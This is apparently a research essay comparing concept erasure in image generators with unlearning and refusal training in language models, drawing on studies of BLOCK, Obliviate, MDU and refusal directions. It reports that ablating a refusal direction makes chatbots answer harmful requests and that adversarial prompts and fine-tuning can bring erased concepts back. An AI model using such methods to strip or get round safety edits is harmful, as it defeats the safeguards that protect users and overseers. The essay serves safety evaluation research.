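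How much of the ability a small model has matters more. An image generator with about a billion weights can draw a convincing golf ball and imitate Van Gogh, and people have used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is about that size, for years. A language model with a billion weights can learn medical vocabulary and some facts, but it can't plan a laboratory procedure. For isolated facts, a controlled experiment is cheaper to run on a small language model. For complex hazardous knowledge, the control would have to be a large model, and no small image generator or language model can replace it.

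Researchers in both fields can also save money by teaching a trained model something new and then making it forget. The control is then a model that didn't get the extra training. This method works best for invented material, such as TOFU's fictional authors. Controls can also be reused. Cho and colleagues used the same image controls for three erasure tests by leaving all three target painters out of the controls' training data.

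An image generator can also need a second control, because excluding Van Gogh's paintings from the training images doesn't remove information about him from the text encoder.

### A separate text encoder

Concept erasure is also a different kind of edit in an image generator, because the encoder is separate and a developer can change only its link to the drawing network. In a typical chatbot, the same weights process the question, store the facts and generate the answer.

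In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) use this link. They test newer generators than most erasure studies do, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and find that all of them have a narrow layer through which information from the text encoder must pass. Their method, BLOCK, replaces that layer with a transcoder, a small network that imitates the layer's output but builds it from separate features, only 32 of which are active for each token.

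BLOCK erases a concept by finding the features that the concept's name activates and changing their output vectors so that together they produce the output for an empty prompt. Suppose "Van Gogh" activates a feature at 4.0, and the empty prompt activates the paired feature at 2.0. BLOCK replaces the Van Gogh feature's output vector with half of the paired feature's vector. Since 4.0 × 0.5 = 2.0, the drawing network receives the same input as it would from the empty prompt. Once the transcoder is ready, erasing a concept takes about a second.

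Kumar and colleagues call the edit persistent because the new layer is part of the generator, so nobody can simply detach it the way they could a filter. This makes the edit harder to undo, but it doesn't mean the edit removed the ability to paint like Van Gogh. That ability is almost certainly intact, because all the weights that draw the picture are unchanged.

Language models can also retain a capability while access to it is blocked, as the wrapper experiments suggest. But no single layer in a language model separates reading a request from carrying it out, so a developer can't be sure of leaving the capability intact or of blocking it completely. If most edits to image generators suppress capabilities rather than remove them, the architecture may be partly responsible, and we couldn't use that proportion to estimate how often unlearning in language models fails in the same way.

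### Telling an image generator to forget

A chatbot can often follow an instruction not to discuss a subject. *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether image generators can do the same. When prompts asked the generators to forget everything about a concept, such as Vincent van Gogh, and then asked for a picture of it, the generators still drew it.

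To find out why, Zhang and colleagues examined CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For ten concepts, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector for the whole prompt and the vector for the concept. Adding the instruction lowered the similarity by only 0.045 on average. Deleting the concept's words lowered it by 0.241, while deleting the instruction's words hardly changed it. The denoiser's cross-attention layers gave some weight to words such as "forget", but almost as much weight to the concept as before. In the finished pictures, CLIP similarity to the concept fell by only 0.0006.

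The main prompt is a slightly odd test because it says to forget Van Gogh and then to draw him, and a person given those contradictory instructions might well draw him. Zhang and colleagues also tried a consistent prompt, which asked for an image that uses no information, style or visual attributes associated with Van Gogh, and SDXL still produced the concept. However, they give only a few example pictures for this test, and they ran no language model on the same prompts.

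The result still makes sense, because CLIP learned from captions, which mostly describe what a picture contains. A generator that relies on CLIP therefore treats "no Van Gogh" mainly as a mention of Van Gogh.

A chatbot's refusal depends on what the request asks for. For example, a chatbot should explain the history of poisons but not how to make one. Stable Diffusion apparently has no ability to weigh requests this way that safety training could build on. Developers could probably train it to return a blank picture whenever a prompt names Van Gogh, but it would be responding to the name, which would reveal little about how a chatbot distinguishes an acceptable request from an unacceptable one when both use the same words.

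Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to generators with CLIP-style encoders. A generator built on a language model might do better and would be an obvious choice for repeating the experiment.

### Erasure, refusal and reasoning

Concept erasure and refusal training also have different aims. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes erasure as a persistent change that prevents a model from generating the target concept for any input. Unlearning has much the same aim. Refusal training succeeds only if the model complies with some requests and declines others.

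The internal evidence from chatbots differs from that for image generators. *Minionese* (2026), a study of chatbot safety across languages, summarises experiments in which removing a single direction from a chatbot's activations made it stop refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Researchers later found many directions with this effect, and a separate direction that represents whether a request is harmful. A chatbot can therefore comply with a request while still representing it as harmful.

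In SAE-Audit, the added direction carries information about the missing content. Removing a refusal direction from a chatbot adds no knowledge of chemistry, so if the chatbot then answers a chemistry question correctly, the knowledge must have come from its weights or from the request. In this respect, refusal experiments in language models are easier to interpret than the corresponding tests of image generators.

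Depicting something is also different from reasoning about it. A picture of a golf ball can be slightly wrong and still show a golf ball, while one wrong step can ruin a procedure. A language model can also work out a missing fact from facts it has kept, and this may take many steps. Image generators do something similar when they assemble a horse from donkeys and jockeys, but this tests only whether the parts fit together visually. A generator's failure to do this is therefore poor evidence that a language model couldn't derive a missing step in a synthesis.

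### Four kinds of model instead of two

Comparing Stable Diffusion with Llama changes two things at once. One makes pictures by diffusion, and the other writes text by predicting the next token. If a recovery test gives different results, either difference could be responsible. Separating them takes two more kinds of model:

| | Diffusion | Next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Stable Diffusion, FLUX | Liquid, Emu3-Gen, Janus-Pro |
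| Text | LLaDA, Dream, DiffusionGemma | Llama, Gemma 4 |

In a hypothetical example, a recovery test succeeds 60% of the time on Stable Diffusion and 20% of the time on Llama. If it succeeds 55% of the time on Janus-Pro, which generates images by next-token prediction, and 25% of the time on LLaDA, which generates text by diffusion, the medium explains most of the gap. Switching from text to images raises the success rate by 35 percentage points on average, while switching from next-token prediction to diffusion raises it by only 5. If the Janus-Pro and LLaDA results were swapped, the generation method would explain most of the gap.

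The comparison also needs a similar edit in all four cells. Researchers have already adapted ESD's approach, in which a frozen copy of the original model supplies the training targets, to token-based image generators and text diffusion models, and a method called ELM applies it to ordinary language models.

### Image generators that predict tokens

Token-based image generators represent each piece of a picture with a visual token from a fixed list, and usually predict the tokens one after another. Some are unified models, in which a single transformer handles both text and pictures. Liquid, for example, adds visual tokens to a language model from Google's Gemma family.

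Erasure methods for diffusion models don't transfer directly. *VCE* (2025) reports poor results from adapting SLD, and *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) also finds that these methods transfer badly. *EAR* (2025) adapted ESD to Janus-Pro with more success. However, in a later comparison in *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026), EAR badly damaged image quality when erasing nudity and left the Coca-Cola logo in 86% of pictures, down from 88% before the edit.

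Shakibania and colleagues trace the difficulty to the order of generation. In a token-based generator, a run with the concept's name and a run without it soon produce different pictures, so comparing their next tokens, as a direct copy of ESD would, is meaningless. Obliviate therefore makes both predictions from the same unfinished picture x:

target = z₀(x, no prompt) − η[z₀(x, c) − z₀(x, no prompt)]

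This is ESD's formula, but z₀ now stands for the frozen model's scores for every possible next token. If a token scores 2 without the name and 5 with it, and η is 2, its target score is 2 − 2 × (5 − 2) = −4. The edited copy trains on these targets at every position in the picture. The table shows how often detectors found the target concept before and after the edit.

| Model | Nudity (adversarial prompts) | Coca-Cola logo | Gore |
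|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 91.6% → 3.2% | 94.6% → 5.2% | 87.7% → 39.1% |
| Emu3-Gen | 82.1% → 11.6% | 98.7% → 4.1% | 86.9% → 56.8% |
| Janus-Pro | 55.8% → 1.1% | 87.8% → 0.2% | 94.7% → 77.8% |

So ESD's principle works in a second architecture, at least for concepts as distinct as a logo. But it is still unclear whether the abilities survive. Shakibania and colleagues took their adversarial prompts from an existing collection and left attacks tailored to the edited models for future work. Their main experiments also include no further training, so they can't show whether harmless fine-tuning would bring the logo back.

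Unified models could allow a closer comparison than the four cells. Researchers could erase Coca-Cola from Liquid's pictures and then ask the same model to describe the logo in words. If it still described the logo accurately, the edit would have affected drawing more than knowledge, and differences between two separately trained networks couldn't explain the result.

### One edit on four image generators

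Kumar and colleagues applied the same methods to diffusion models and to two versions of Infinity, which predicts visual tokens from coarse to fine resolution. The table shows how often a vision-language model did not find the target in pictures that should have shown it. The "unedited" figures are derived from its accuracy on pictures from the original models.

| Generator | Style: unedited | Style: UCE | Style: BLOCK | Object: unedited | Object: UCE | Object: BLOCK |
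|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 37.9% | 61.8% | 69.6% | 5.7% | 84.5% | 68.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 68.2% | 67.4% | 88.6% | 4.7% | 87.5% | 93.2% |
| Infinity-2B | 61.2% | 68.6% | 86.8% | 4.4% | 72.5% | 91.2% |
| Infinity-8B | 36.8% | 76.8% | 85.4% | 3.6% | 75.4% | 90.2% |

UCE apparently had no effect on style in FLUX. It scored 67.4% on style removal, but the unedited model already failed to show a recognisable style in 68.2% of its pictures. The object results are more informative because all four original models drew the objects reliably.

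Kumar and colleagues also tested BLOCK against adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a method first developed for Stable Diffusion 1.4. BLOCK cut the prompts' success rate by 57% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, 45% on FLUX, and 42% and 65% on the two Infinity models. The ranges overlap, so for this edit, the way a model generates pictures made no consistent difference. This is the best evidence available, but it may not extend to other edits, because BLOCK acts before picture generation begins and so should depend little on what happens afterwards.

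Even measuring tools can fail to transfer between image generators. The style classifier from UnlearnCanvas, trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, recognised the intended style in only 2 to 6% of pictures from these four models, so Kumar and colleagues had to replace it.

Less is known about how well edits to newer generators hold up under further training. When He and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX after editing it with UCE, people judged 7 of 50 pictures unsafe, compared with 9 of 50 for a version fine-tuned the same way without the edit. The edit's benefit seems to have mostly disappeared, although a difference of two pictures could easily be chance. They couldn't run the same test on SDXL because UCE sometimes made it produce grey, noisy pictures.

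### Language models that use diffusion

LLaDA and Dream are text diffusion models with 8 billion and 7 billion weights, respectively. They start with an answer in which every token is hidden and fill in the blanks over repeated steps, in no fixed order. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduced MDU, the first unlearning method designed for these models. MDU trains the model to fill in the blanks as the original model would without seeing the question. Many image erasure methods do much the same with a concept's name in place of the question, and Lee and colleagues cite ESD as a precedent.

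On TOFU's fictional authors, overlap between LLaDA's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.88 to 0.03 for the authors it was meant to forget, and from 0.87 to 0.51 for those it was meant to keep. A different setting preserved answers about the authors to be kept (0.87) but often produced garbled text about the forgotten ones. In a separate experiment on real people, the model named Bruce Willis instead of Bruce Lee as the star of *Enter the Dragon*.

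Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, found that some of the garbled answers still contained the forgotten fact, such as an author's birthplace. They attribute this partly to the training objective, which has almost no effect where the model is nearly certain of a token. Before unlearning, LLaDA gave the original token a probability above 90% at 92% of the positions they tested. After nine passes of training with MDU's objective, it still did so at 36% of them. Reversing the two distributions in the objective reduced the share to 8.5%. Some of these tokens must be ordinary words that any model could guess from the rest of the sentence, so the figures overstate how much knowledge remained.

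With this change and another to the training targets, the improved method reduced the overlap for forgotten authors to 0.03 on LLaDA and left the overlap for other authors almost unchanged. The overlap for forgotten authors stayed close to zero when Garber and Tirer reworded the questions. But LLaDA gave an empty answer to 72% of the questions about forgotten authors, and Dream to 99%. Garber and Tirer consider an empty answer safer than a wrong one because it can't leak anything. But it also reveals the edit, as ESD's pictures without any style do, because a model trained only on the retained data would guess.

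Neither study's main experiments include relearning, so it isn't known how much either method removed. Text diffusion would also allow a cleaner version of the unfinished-picture test, in which the original model fills in part of an answer and the unlearned model completes it. Researchers could read exactly which words they had passed on, whereas an unfinished picture may contain a faint church that nobody notices. Lee and colleagues' examples suggest that this would work. When the original LLaDA was given only the words "The author's full name is", without the question, it completed them with the wrong name, so the partial answer had supplied the sentence structure but not the fact.

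DiffusionGemma is probably the best model for comparing the two ways of generating text, because it shares its base architecture with an ordinary language model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. Engels and colleagues found that a monitor could extract information about as easily from one model's written reasoning as from the other's. DiffusionGemma also passes vectors between its denoising steps, but keeping only the eight most likely tokens at each position did not reduce its performance. A handover test could therefore use readable tokens for this model too. Engels and colleagues studied transparency and did not test unlearning.

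The order of generation may matter more for refusal. According to *A2D* (2025), simple refusal training in next-token models typically affects only the first few tokens of an answer. A text diffusion model can fill in the end of a sentence before the beginning, so it may not have this weakness, or it may have a different one. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) investigates this by tracking when and where words such as "sorry" and "can't" appear during denoising. If refusal works differently in these models, some of what researchers have learned about it will apply only to next-token models.

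### What each kind of model can test

Image generators are most useful for finding out whether a recovery test works. That requires three models: one that shows the ability, one that has it but hides it, and one that never had it. Researchers can build all three with the same design and give the first two a complete ability, such as painting in a given style, so they can see exactly what a test brings back. Controls such as Blank Canvas have already exposed tests that supplied the ability they were meant to detect, and language-model tests can have the same flaw.

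A test that passes these checks on image generators would still need to be checked on language models. Small language models can provide all three cases with fewer resources, as the experiments with Korean and medicine did, so image generators aren't essential even here. They are most helpful when an ability returns in fragments, which a score for correct answers can't detect.

Refusal has to be studied in language models, because only they combine knowledge of a dangerous subject with a learned decision about whether to use it. Current image generators offer no good substitute for that decision. Complex hazardous knowledge also has to be studied in language models. Researchers will need a capable one to test whether a model can infer erased facts about a pathogen from the biology it retains, however well they understand the erasure of concepts such as golf balls from image generators.
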